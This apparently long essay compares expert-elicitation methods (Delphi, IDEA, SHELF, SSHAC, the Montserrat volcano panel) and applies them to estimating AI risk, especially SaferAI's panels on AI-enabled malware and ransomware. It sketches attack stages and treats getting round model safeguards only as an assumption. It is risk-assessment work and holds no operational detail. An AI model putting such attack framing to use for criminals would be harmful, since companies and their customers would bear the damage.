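Suppose a developer's head of security opens the discussion by saying that no graduate could get past the first machine. Because second estimates are private, a junior colleague can disagree without her boss finding out. But she still knows the claim came from him, and she may defer to him anyway.

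The Reef study showed little sign of this. People changed a median of only three of their 13 best guesses, so they were, if anything, too attached to their first answers. But they were volunteers who shared comments through a facilitator's daily email, which gives a forceful speaker few advantages. Burgman's workshops are better evidence because people met face to face, and average accuracy improved in all six. None of these participants had a product launch that depended on their answers. Hanea and colleagues say they don't yet know whether their findings hold where people seek status or guard information, and both are likely inside an AI company.

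A mistake that everyone shares is harder to deal with, because averaging cancels errors only if they differ. If *n* people's errors are equally large and have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the typical error of their average, as a fraction of one person's, is

√((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*).

If eight equally accurate people make unrelated errors, the typical error of their average is 35% of one person's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 75%, and increasing the panel to 58 people only reduces it to 71%. Shared error may explain why pooling all 58 Reef participants gave results no better than an average group of five to nine.

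Discussion can increase that correlation by spreading one person's mistake to the rest. News of coral bleaching in the northern Reef spread while the groups were discussing a question about southern reefs, and participants typically raised their estimates. Hemming and colleagues saw this as some evidence that recent news had swayed them. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* reports that the loss of independence in the forecasting tournament was modest and that the gain in group accuracy made up for it. That is reassuring about typical questions, but one persuasive, false claim about a model could still mislead a panel on the question that matters. An auditor could at least see which claim changed people's estimates by comparing the two sets of estimates with the dated comments.

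Small groups are accurate enough on average, but they offer little protection against an outlier or a withdrawal. About a quarter of the Reef participants withdrew after the first round, so the study recommends recruiting 10 to 12 people per group. The guide excludes anyone who withdraws from the final average, because their misunderstandings were never corrected and they may no longer stand by their answers. Including these answers made the Reef results slightly worse. However, most of the Reef dropouts had been too busy to continue, whereas a company's panel might lose its main dissenter. The record should therefore also show the result with the dropouts' answers included, as in a Delphi study.

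### One question under four protocols

When the five specialists judged the chance that more than 20 graduates would succeed, specialist 5 said 60% because of a published software flaw. The Delphi organiser passed on her point, but nobody could question her about it. In an IDEA discussion, a colleague could ask her which versions have the flaw, and she might check and find that half the machines on the test network run a corrected version.

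Suppose the second private estimates are 10%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 35%. The equal-weight average is 18%. If specialist 5 had earned half the total weight on calibration questions, the weighted average would be about 24%, compared with 36% for the first estimates with the same weights. A developer with a limit of 25% would then make a different decision because of the discussion, and the file would show that specialist 5 changed her mind because of a fact about the software that anyone can check.

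IDEA can use calibration weights like these if organisers add calibration questions and either ask for fixed percentiles or convert the four answers into percentiles by a rule they state in advance.

The Sheffield method, known as SHELF, takes discussion further by asking experts to agree on one distribution. As *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes it, experts first give individual judgements with a trained facilitator's help, then meet to discuss them. If they can't agree naturally, they consider how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views after hearing the discussion.

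| | Contact between experts | Final answer | What an outsider can recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries and reasons | Median or another statistic from the last round | The final answer |
| Classical model | None needed | Average weighted by calibration questions | The weights and the final answer |
| IDEA | Open discussion, then private estimates | Average with equal or calibration weights | The final answer, and the weights if used |
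| SHELF | Open discussion until the group agrees | One agreed distribution | Summaries of the first judgements, but not the agreed answer |

Unlike IDEA's standard questions, SHELF produces a full probability distribution, and all the experts have accepted it. But no formula connects their first judgements to the agreed distribution. If the five specialists began with a mean of 21% and agreed on 12%, an outsider could read the facilitator's notes on why, but could not calculate whether 12% followed from their first judgements.

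## What nuclear safety and volcanology require of the record

Readers of the Rasmussen report could not derive its final distributions from the experts' answers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a fixed formula when it used expert panels again for NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five US nuclear plants. Where the experts on a panel disagreed, the analysts averaged their distributions with equal weights.

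Ralph Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt later drew on their experience of the study to set out a procedure in seven steps, which Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, adapted for earthquakes:

1. Choose the technical questions.
2. Choose the experts.
3. Discuss the questions with the experts and refine them.
4. Train the experts in giving probabilities.
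5. Elicit their judgements.
6. Analyse and combine the answers, and resolve disagreements.
7. Document and communicate the results.

Anyone with the individual distributions can reproduce an equal-weight average, but Budnitz and colleagues point out that it doesn't take the experts' reasons into account. Suppose two security specialists put the chance that more than 20 graduates succeed at 10% and 50%, and disagree only about whether the test network runs software with a known flaw. The average is 30%. If someone then checks the software and finds no flaw, the average stays at 30% unless the second specialist changes her estimate.

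### Two studies of the same sites

Equal weights caused more trouble in earthquake studies. In 1989 two teams published estimates of the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, covered most of the same ones. Each team produced hazard curves, which show the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength.

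At most sites the two mean curves differed significantly, while the medians differed much less. This alarmed regulators and engineers because the choice between the studies affected policy. The NRC has since noted that individual experts within each study also differed significantly from one another.

Livermore and EPRI had handled their experts differently. Livermore questioned individuals about where earthquakes start and how often, while EPRI grouped geoscientists into teams and questioned each team. To estimate how strongly the ground would shake, Livermore asked each member of a panel to weight a set of published models. EPRI's analysts chose three models after a series of workshops and set the weights themselves. An unusual choice by one Livermore expert therefore went straight into the average, whereas at EPRI the analysts would have had to adopt it first.

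One expert can dominate a mean when the probabilities are very small and vary by powers of ten. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1, 1, 2, 3 and 100 in 100,000. The median is 2 in 100,000, but the mean is about 21, and the last expert accounts for 93% of it. Budnitz and colleagues report that in some past studies one outlying expert outweighed all the others, and that even that expert would not have called the result representative. In one study an expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, could occur throughout the northwestern United States.

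It is less clear how much of the gap between Livermore and EPRI came from a single person. Several later comparisons helped explain parts of the gap, but none explained all of it. Livermore questioned its ground-motion experts again in the early 1990s, this time asking them to estimate the shaking for particular magnitudes and distances instead of weighting models. Even then, the experts had only a one-day workshop and little contact with one another.

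### The committee's answer

In 1993 the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz. The committee chose to recommend a better method for future studies instead of searching the old ones for errors, although some of those involved wanted it to decide which study was right. Its main conclusion was that disagreements between earthquake hazard studies usually come more from how the analysts gather and combine information than from the underlying science.

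The committee wanted each study to represent the range of interpretations that informed specialists could defend, and how much credibility each deserved. It did not expect experts to agree on a correct model. "Informed" means having seen the same data and joined the same discussions as the panel. The study should estimate what the whole technical community would think if everyone in it were informed in this sense.

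At the committee's trial workshops, experts still disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if they could have only one. When the organisers asked them to divide weight among all the models, their answers were remarkably similar. This is encouraging about the procedure, but the experts could have agreed on the weights and all been wrong about how the ground would move.

The committee blamed many past difficulties on confusion about what experts were supposed to be doing, so it separated four roles:

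- A proponent argues for a particular model or interpretation.
- A resource expert knows a particular set of data or a technique, such as the faults near the site.
- An evaluator compares all the competing interpretations and judges how credible each one is.
- An integrator combines the evaluations into a distribution that represents the technical community.

One person can take different roles at different times, provided everyone knows which role she is in. At an AI developer, the engineer who built a cyberattack test could serve as a resource expert, and a colleague who is sure the model is harmless could serve as a proponent. Either might also make a good evaluator, but would have to stop defending the test or the model while in that role.

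SSHAC also requires the integrator to take responsibility for the result, so an analyst can't average other people's estimates and then disclaim the answer. In earlier studies, it was often unclear whether the experts, the analysts or the sponsors stood behind the final figures. Sackman made much the same complaint about Delphi.

### Four levels of study

The committee thought only some questions needed a panel, so it defined four levels of study. Analysts choose a level based on how contentious the question is, how much it affects the result, and what resources they have.

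| Level | How the integrator reaches a distribution |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews the literature and weighs the published models |
| 2 | Also contacts proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | Also brings them together to debate their interpretations |
| 4 | Organises a panel of evaluators, leads their discussions and combines their judgements |

A single study can mix levels. Budnitz and colleagues describe a hypothetical engineer assessing a bridge in southern Illinois. For an ordinary bridge, she could read earlier hazard studies and choose the weights herself. If it were the largest suspension bridge in the Midwest, and federal money depended on how often large prehistoric earthquakes had struck, she might hold workshops on that question and use a Level 1 review for the other questions. A developer could similarly reserve its panel for the one or two dangerous abilities that a new model might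 plausibly have acquired.

Level 4 was the most novel part of the guidance and had the least evidence behind it. When the committee published its report, nobody had carried out the full process, although the committee had tried parts of it in its workshops.

Each member of a Level 4 panel answers every question twice. She first gives her own best estimate and her uncertainty about it, then estimates what the whole technical community would say if it had the panel's information. The specialist who put the graduates' chances at 60% might give 25% as her second answer, and the integrator would then see that she knows her view is unusual. But that second answer is about other people's opinions, so a trial with real graduates could not show whether it was right.

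Panel members must also be willing to evaluate views other than their own. For a study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, the organisers agreed in advance that they could remove an expert who came unprepared, disrupted the workshops or insisted on a single theory. Writing such rules beforehand protects experts from arbitrary removal. But managers at an AI company could use the last rule against an employee who kept insisting that a model was dangerous, so the record should include her estimates and the reason she was removed.

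### When an outlier loses weight

The committee preferred equal weights and designed the discussions to justify them. Equal weights are appropriate only if the experts are equally credible, have seen the same evidence and fairly represent the wider community. If one of five panellists defends a model that nobody else accepts, equal weighting gives that model a fifth of the total. Adding four people who agree with the other panellists would reduce its share to a ninth.

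This reasoning produced the weight of 1/100 that Cooke and Goossens quoted. An outlier who is asked who agrees with him may admit that he is the only one among a hundred specialists with his view, and the integrator can then weight him accordingly. In the example of five experts above, giving the last one a weight of 1/100 and dividing the rest equally among the other four would cut the mean from about 21 to 2.7 in 100,000.

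Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as an expert who both differs greatly from the rest of the panel and cannot support her interpretation with solid data or reasoning. The specialist who bases her 60% on a published software flaw would therefore keep her full weight. But the integrator and the other panellists decide whether her reasons are good enough, so the rule doesn't protect an expert who is right but fails to persuade them.

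The rule also affects high risk estimates more than low ones. A very low estimate hardly changes the mean, and Budnitz and colleagues advise integrators not to spend time down-weighting an expert whose estimate has little effect. The experts given less weight will therefore nearly always be those who see unusual danger. The committee expected down-weighting to be rare, and wanted the expert to have every opportunity to defend her position to the panel and the reviewers. A developer that adopted the rule should also publish the equal-weight result, so that readers can see how much discounting one expert lowered the risk estimate.

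An integrator may feel that no fixed set of weights represents the evidence. The committee allows him to study the experts' arguments, draw his own distribution, show it to them and revise it in response to their criticism. It calls this "weighing" rather than "weighting". In the dispute over the software flaw, he could move the answer towards 10% because the evidence supports the expert who gave that figure. He would have to publish the individual distributions and his reasons, but nobody could recompute his result from them. The committee considers explicit weights highly desirable where feasible, partly because they let others compare evaluations and discourage experts from giving extreme opinions they can't defend.

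### Reviewers who attend from the start

Reviewers usually see a study when it is nearly finished. For complex questions, the committee strongly recommended participatory peer review, in which reviewers follow the work and can ask for changes throughout. They examine both the science and the procedure, including whether the integrator has considered the full range of views. They are normally expected to endorse the study at the end.

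The committee particularly emphasized reviewing the procedure because procedural mistakes can be harder to find afterwards than technical ones. For example, by the time METR could point out that the lowest answer option in the Opus 4.6 survey was too broad, all 16 employees had answered. A reviewer who saw the draft questionnaire could have had the option changed in a few minutes.

Reviewers who help to shape a study lose some independence, as the committee acknowledged. They may be reluctant to criticise questions they approved earlier. A developer could reduce this problem by also asking someone who took no part in the study to review the finished record.

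### Two tiers of documentation

The committee considered documentation as important as technical competence. Outsiders need it to review the study, later analysts need it to update the results, and the sponsor needs a record of the process it paid for. Budnitz and colleagues divide the documentation into two tiers.

| | Tier 1: published | Tier 2: kept by the analysts |
|---|---|---|
| People | Participants, their roles, and the authors who are professionally responsible | Detailed records of internal reviews |
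| Method | What the organisers asked the experts, how they asked it and how they combined the answers | Data the experts considered, supporting calculations and details of the software |
| Results | Mean and percentile hazard curves, and how the results change under other assumptions | Inputs, intermediate results and data files that a computer can read |
| External review | Reviewers' names and main findings | Details of the review, as appropriate |

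This arrangement would suit AI companies. They could publish the question, the pooling rule and the percentiles. An expert's account of how a model could help an attacker could go in the second tier, where an approved auditor could read it. However, the committee asked for second-tier material to be auditable only "if appropriate", and left the analysts to keep it. AI developers would need a firmer rule about who may see the material, because otherwise they could hide anything embarrassing there.

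The published results must also show which assumptions matter most. Analysts break down the total hazard by earthquake source, magnitude and distance, and report how much each contributes. A reader can then see, for example, that one fault accounts for most of the hazard and that a dispute about another makes little difference. A similar breakdown of an AI model's risk might show that the estimate depends mainly on whether attackers can get past the model's safeguards, and hardly at all on its score in a particular test.

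SSHAC's standard for choosing experts is weaker. The Yucca Mountain organisers looked for professional reputation, relevant experience, publications, communication skills and a willingness to consider other people's theories. These are reasonable requirements for a productive workshop, but Burgman and colleagues found that reputation and publications are poor guides to accuracy.

Nobody can easily check the final hazard curves either, since they concern shaking that a site may experience once in thousands of years. The committee instead aimed for results that would stay stable for five to ten years unless significant new evidence appeared. Stability helps reactor designers, and large changes without new evidence would be a bad sign, but a wrong answer can also be stable, particularly if later panels start from an earlier panel's answer.

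A National Academies review credited the committee with substantial contributions to the foundations and practice of earthquake hazard analysis. Fifteen years after the original guidance, the NRC published a companion volume, NUREG-2117, with practical advice drawn from studies that had used it. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018), published as NUREG-2213, revised the advice again. NRC staff also took part in a Level 2 study of how soil and rock affect shaking, which the agency issued in 2021. This long use shows that a regulator can sustain the procedure, but it is not evidence that the estimates are accurate.

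### A standing panel on Montserrat

Volcanologists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat could compare their forecasts with events because they made new forecasts every few months about a volcano that kept erupting. The Soufrière Hills volcano became active in July 1995. In June 1997 part of its lava dome collapsed and sent a pyroclastic flow, a fast current of hot gas and rock, through an area that the authorities had closed to the public, killing 19 people. The eruptions also destroyed the capital, Plymouth, and the island's population fell from about 12,000 to just over 4,000. *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009) puts the economic losses at more than $1 billion by 2001.

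Scientists began the first full risk assessment at a meeting in Antigua in December 1997, according to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory. The British government, which is responsible for protecting the islanders from the volcano, appointed a panel that became the Scientific Advisory Committee in 2003. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, describe how the panel worked over more than 17 years. It usually met every six months and updated its assessment when the volcano's behaviour changed significantly.

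At each meeting the members reviewed the observatory's latest measurements, computer models of eruptions, and the history of similar volcanoes. They considered between 10 and 30 scenarios, such as a large dome collapse or a sideways blast. For each one they gave a probability and an uncertainty range, typically for the following 12 months. The number of scenarios was limited because experts found the process tiring. The analysts combined the answers using Cooke's classical model.

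To show officials how many people might die, as well as how likely the dome was to collapse, the analysts combined the experts' probabilities with census data on where people lived. Their program simulated a possible year many times, each time drawing different events from the distributions and counting the people in their path. The estimated yearly risk of ten or more deaths, for example, was the share of simulated years with at least ten deaths.

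The results given to officials and the public generally opened with a statement of whether the overall risk in the populated area had risen, fallen or stayed the same. One graph showed the probability of exceeding each number of deaths. Another compared the yearly risk to one person living in each zone with the risks of familiar jobs and everyday hazards. The panel separately estimated the extra risk to people who worked near the volcano. In May 2003 it also showed officials how much extending the evacuated area would reduce the risk of mass casualties.

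Within a few weeks of each assessment, the panel published a four- or five-page summary and a much longer report with the full technical analysis. It kept the same method from 1997 so that people could compare assessments without mistaking a change in the calculations for a change in the danger. Anthropic's staff surveys lack this continuity because the company changed them substantially between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

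The panel also stated that its estimates were valid only until the next "significant event" at the volcano, because the conditions under which the experts had judged the probabilities would then no longer apply. An AI developer could likewise state which events would invalidate a capability judgement, such as the release of much better tools for running the model.

### How the forecasts compared with events

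Aspinall and Wadge tested 110 of the panel's probabilities against what happened. They used the Brier skill score, which compares a forecast with a simple baseline. For one event, the ordinary Brier score is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The skill score is

1 − (panel's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and any forecast that does better than the baseline scores above 0. Of the 110 forecasts, 75 concerned events that could kill people, and 83% of these scored above 0. Aspinall and Wadge add that no event had surprised the scientists or exceeded their scenarios in size or intensity.

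The panel's record is better than most expert panels can show, but it is less impressive than it sounds. The baseline is described only as "uninformed". If the baseline gave every event a 50% chance, the panel would have scored above 0 whenever it gave the correct outcome more than a 50% chance. A baseline that used the volcano's history, such as how often the dome had collapsed in previous years, would have been harder to beat.

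The proportion of positive scores also can't show whether the panel was well calibrated. Suppose the panel had given five events a 20% chance each and one of them happened. Against a 50% baseline, four of the five forecasts would score above 0. The same four would score above 0 if the panel had given each event a 1% chance, although it would then have badly underestimated the danger. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a town would need to know whether events the panel gave a 1% chance happened about 1% of the time.

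The test also does not show whether calibration weights helped, because it compares the panel with the baseline and not with an equal-weight average of the same experts. Aspinall and Wadge had themselves taken part in the process they were assessing. But the panel gave numbers that could be checked against events, and other people can use its published reports to repeat the test.

### What the authorities did with the advice

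The record contains much less about what happened after the panel's advice reached the authorities. They changed the boundaries of the restricted zones many times, and most changes were consistent with the panel's estimates, but Aspinall and Wadge could link few, if any, to specific advice from the panel. The authorities gave no formal account of their reasoning, and the observatory, which handled daily guidance, separately recommended changes to the official hazard level. An outsider can therefore check the forecasts but often can't tell whether they influenced a decision.

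Nobody had decided how much risk was acceptable. Some islanders were willing to live or work with a higher risk than the authorities wanted to allow, and the panel's estimates could inform that dispute but not settle it. A farmer who would otherwise lose his land might accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death, while an official who would have to answer for the deaths might not.

Several pyroclastic flows later travelled closer to populated areas and could have killed people if officials had not updated the access restrictions. Aspinall and Wadge credit such measures with preventing any deaths from the volcano after June 1997. This is plausible, but most of the population had left, and there was no similar island without a panel to compare it with. The observatory's daily monitoring may also deserve much of the credit.

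### The conditions that AI lacks

Both procedures depended on an organisation willing to pay for repeated judgements, a physical system that changed little between assessments, and measurements that experts could learn from.

| | Earthquakes in the eastern US | Montserrat | AI capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions the judgement | The NRC, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry | The British government | Usually the developer |
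| How long it should last | Five to ten years | Until the next significant event | Until a new model or much better tools |
| What experts can learn from | Geological data and smaller earthquakes, but few large ones | Continuous monitoring and repeated eruptions | Tests, trials and a short history of use |

Expert elicitation on AI risk most obviously lacks an outside commissioner. In the Anthropic surveys, the company wrote the question, chose the respondents, interpreted the answers and made the decision the answers were meant to inform. Outside commissioning is the easiest condition to meet, because it requires an institution rather than a scientific advance. A government could appoint a standing panel, as Britain did, or developers could fund one jointly.

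Ideally, more than one organisation would commission an elicitation. Engineers noticed the problems with the earthquake studies only because the NRC and the electricity industry had paid different teams to assess the same sites. If Livermore's study had been the only one published, its mean curves might have been accepted as the state of the science. Two separate panels judging the same AI model could likewise expose a badly framed question or a dominant expert.

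A stable system is harder to provide for AI. The faults under Illinois will be almost unchanged in ten years. The volcano changed much faster, but it repeated itself. Wadge, Voight and colleagues, in *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, count five phases of lava-dome growth between 1995 and 2010, so experts who had watched one phase knew something about the next. In the eight months after November 2025, Anthropic assessed at least four new models and rewrote its threshold for automated research. Even one model can become more capable after release if someone builds better software around it. A panel's experience with the last model may therefore be a poor guide to the next, particularly if the new one can do something no earlier model could.

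AI developers can produce a test result far more quickly than geologists can observe a large earthquake, but they lack a long series of observed outcomes for the questions that matter, such as whether people with little training have carried out serious attacks with a model's help. Models also score near the maximum on many of the tests, so a developer can't always use the same test to compare successive models.

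The earthquake studies show that a developer can keep good records even without outcomes to check the judgements against. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that scientists did not fully understand what caused them, yet SSHAC could still require named roles, published methods and outside reviewers. AI developers could meet those requirements now. To build a forecast record like Montserrat's, they would also have to ask experts repeatedly, in the same form, about events whose outcomes will be known within months.

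## Expert panels on AI-enabled cyberattack

SaferAI asked cybersecurity specialists the same question five times in a pilot study, changing only how capable the AI model was. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which was meant to turn a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, into a probability of harm. Developers publish such scores for each new model, but a score of 50% doesn't show how much more likely a criminal's attack is to succeed.

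The specialists considered an attack on a large American company. A criminal group sends tailored emails to the company's employees, gets into its systems, installs malware, takes over administrator accounts, and then steals data or demands a ransom. The pilot covered only one step, creating and deploying the malware. The specialists had to assume that the emails had worked and that the group could use the model freely, either by getting round its safeguards or by obtaining a copy. Their answers therefore don't account for the chance that criminals fail to get that access to the model.

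### Five tasks in two hours

The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which players analyse or break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took over each challenge, which is a rough measure of difficulty. Murray and colleagues chose five tasks related to writing malware, with fastest times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the group would be to create working malware if that task was the hardest the model could solve. As a starting point, they gave the experts an estimate from professional forecasters in an earlier study, who put the group's chance without a model at 25%.

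The organisers invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted and nine attended. The online workshop lasted two hours. The organisers split the experts into two groups, separating those from the same organisation. Each task took 15 minutes. Experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and enter an estimate with a short reason, five minutes to discuss their group's answers, and two and a half minutes to enter a final estimate. This was a compressed version of the IDEA protocol, and experts gave a single probability instead of lowest, highest and best estimates.

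Two experts left after the first hour, so seven answered everything. Murray and colleagues then excluded two people's answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that both had misread the question. In the remaining answers, the group's estimated chance of success was 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

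They fitted a curve through the estimates for the five tasks so that the results could be applied to any model. Someone with a new model finds the hardest task it solves reliably, looks up how long that task took the fastest human team, and reads the probability off the curve, so no new panel has to meet. The method also helps auditors, because the experts have settled what each score means before the developer knows its model's score.

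### What the answer table records

The paper prints the experts' answers, which makes it possible to recompute the averages. These are the final estimates, with Group A on the left (experts 1 to 4) and Group B on the right (5 to 7):

| Hardest task solved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 28% | 29% | 28% | 28% | 25.5% | 30% | 25.5% | 28% |
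| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 45% | 41% | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable (2 hours) | 40% | – | 32% | 45% | 30% | – | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (4 hours) | 60% | – | 55% | 60% | 33% | – | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF (5½ hours) | 70% | – | 70% | 75% | 38% | – | 38% | 58% |

Expert 6's first answer on the easiest task was 75%, while no other expert went above 35%. After five minutes of discussion, Expert 6 lowered it to 30%. That revision accounts for most of the fall in the panel's average from 35% to 28%. Without Expert 6, the average would have been about 28% before the discussion and 27% after it.

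The most likely explanation is that Expert 6 had misunderstood the question, since solving a seven-minute puzzle could hardly triple a criminal group's chances. But the space for a reason is blank, so an auditor can't tell whether Expert 6 corrected a mistake or gave in to the group. The form had one space for reasons on each task, and experts didn't have to explain their revisions.

The table contains five complete sets of answers and two that stop after the second task, which fits the two people who left early. The answers that Murray and colleagues excluded, from two other experts, therefore seem to be missing from it. Those two experts may well have misread the question, but a reader can't check this or find out whether their estimates were high or low. Printing the excluded answers in a separate table would have solved the problem.

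The paper names nine participants in its acknowledgements but labels the answers with numbers instead of names, much as Cooke and Goossens recommend. One of the nine is an author of the paper. If he is among the five who completed the table, he supplied a fifth of the estimates for the harder tasks.

Solving time may also be a poor measure of difficulty. In the table, Unbreakable took the fastest team almost three times as long as Network Tools, yet its average estimate was no higher. Expert 1 thought Unbreakable was more tedious than creative and gave it a lower estimate. Others in the workshop noted that a task can take a long time just because it depends on obscure knowledge.

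### Opposite readings of the same success

The two groups nearly agreed on the easiest task, with averages of 28% and 27%. On the hardest, Group A's average was 72% and Group B's was 38%.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solved hard problems for them would help a great deal. It also thought the harder tasks came close to real malware development. Group B replied, in effect, that each challenge is a tidy, isolated puzzle, while a real attacker must handle many connected problems at once. It added that few people know how to get good work out of a model.

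The average for the hardest task is 58%, but none of the five experts in the table gave a final answer between 38% and 70%, so all five fall outside the published range of 40–65%. That range seems to describe uncertainty about the average rather than the range of expert opinion.

An auditor who sees the split learns what the estimate depends on. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards once the estimate passed 50%, the average and Group A's answers would trigger them, but Group B's would not. The auditor could then ask why the developer believed one group over the other. More Cybench results wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the groups interpret them differently. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift trials instead.

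The split also suggests that the panel contained fewer independent opinions than it had members. On the fourth task, Group A's answers moved from 55%, 40% and 60% to 60%, 55% and 60%, while Group B's moved from 35% and 32% to 33% each. Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but widened the gap between their averages from 18 percentage points to 25. On the last task, Expert 5 wrote that the discussion had shifted attention from how hard the challenge was to whether it resembled a real network. There is no similar note for Expert 6.

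However, discussion can't explain the whole split. The groups' first answers to the second task already differed, at 35–55% in Group A and 25–30% in Group B, when they had discussed little more than the first task. The people in Group B may have been more sceptical to begin with. A final joint session would have let each group answer the other's argument and shown whether either argument changed anyone's mind.

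Some of the uncertainty came from the question itself. Experts asked how well defended the company was, how good the criminals were at using AI, and how long they had. They also wondered whether the model could solve the task every time or had done so only once. Several noticed that they tended to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Answers such as 25.1% and 25.5% suggest that the 25% starting point also strongly influenced estimates.

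### Nine scenarios and one human panel

In SaferAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine attack scenarios, from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to a state that steals missile designs. For each, they estimated the yearly financial damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They first set these factors for a world without useful AI, then estimated how models of different ability would change them.

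A human panel worked on only one scenario, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies by a criminal group of about ten people. Simulated panels supplied the estimates for the other eight, using a technique that *Scalable Delphi* (2026) evaluates. Nine of the 43 specialists SaferAI approached joined the human panel. They estimated ten factors at five levels of model ability, so each expert had 50 questions per round. This time they worked at their own pace and gave IDEA's usual ranges and confidence levels. Experienced forecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds.

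The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while the spread of their probability estimates stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attacks a group might launch has no obvious limit.

The discussion suggests that the experts also disagreed about how crime works. Some argued that technical skill isn't what keeps people out of ransomware. Gangs rent their tools to affiliates, and LockBit, once one of the largest, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download. Their colleagues answered that victims take a threat more seriously if they recognise the gang's name. The experts were also unsure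 whether a model that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom, and a benchmark of hacking tasks can't resolve this or the disagreement about what keeps people out of ransomware.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. For individual experts, the correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. This correlation doesn't measure calibration, because an expert who knows something the others don't should be both far from the group and confident. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that all nine experts might be far from the truth.

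Two odd answers show why experts should give reasons with their estimates. One expert gave a value a third as large as the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. The first looks like an oversight. The second could be a considered view, for example if the expert was estimating the size of a ransom, which several experts thought depended on what the company could afford.

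The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It publishes them so that other specialists can find the particular estimates they dispute. This is sensible, but it means a developer couldn't yet cite the results as grounds for releasing a model.

The method calls for caution partly because it places models on the scale coarsely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved roughly half of Cybench, which Murray and colleagues treated as equivalent to solving every task up to 45 minutes. But the human panel had considered only five Cybench tasks, and the hardest one below that level took 11 minutes. Murray and colleagues therefore used the panel's answers for the 11-minute task, which probably understated what the model could do.

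The second benchmark, BountyBench, consists of real software flaws. Murray and colleagues ranked its tasks by difficulty and judged that the best system could manage the 14th of 47. For the human panel, they then used the answers about a flaw in the program LibreChat. The text ranks this flaw 13th, but a table in the same appendix ranks it 16th. If the table is right, under their own rule they should have used the third-easiest task, and the estimate for current models would probably have been lower. Outsiders can catch such an error only because Murray and colleagues published both the ranking and the rule.

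### From many estimates to one distribution

To combine the answers, SaferAI used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws possible values at random many times and records the results. Suppose two experts estimate three factors, and that these are the averages of their distributions:

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 100 | 10% | $100,000 | $1 million |
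| Second expert | 400 | 30% | $200,000 | $24 million |

The simulation then has three steps:

1. The program picks an expert at random, say the second, and draws one value for each factor from her distributions. It might draw 350 attempts, a 32% chance and $150,000.
2. It multiplies them, which gives yearly damage of $16.8 million.
3. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the average and spread of the results.

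About half the results will scatter around $1 million and half around $24 million, so the average will be about $12.5 million. Averaging each factor first would have given 250 attempts, a 20% chance of success and $150,000 in damage per success, which multiply to only $7.5 million. That figure is lower because averaging the factors separately loses the link between them: the expert who expects more attempts also expects them to succeed more often and do more damage. Drawing every value from one expert at a time preserves that link. Since each expert is equally likely to be picked, the method is equivalent to pooling their distributions for the total damage with equal weights.

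The average of $12.5 million still doesn't show how much the experts disagree, so the record should include the whole distribution. An outsider who has each expert's distributions and the program could also rerun the simulation without one of the experts. In this example, removing the second expert would lower the estimate to $1 million.

Simulation can't correct a mistake that the experts share, and multiplication makes it worse. In the ransomware scenario, the panel put the chances of the six attack stages it estimated at 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and 30% without AI, which multiply to about 3%. If a panel overestimated each stage by only a tenth, its figure for the whole attack would be 77% too high.

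### Biological weapons and loss of control

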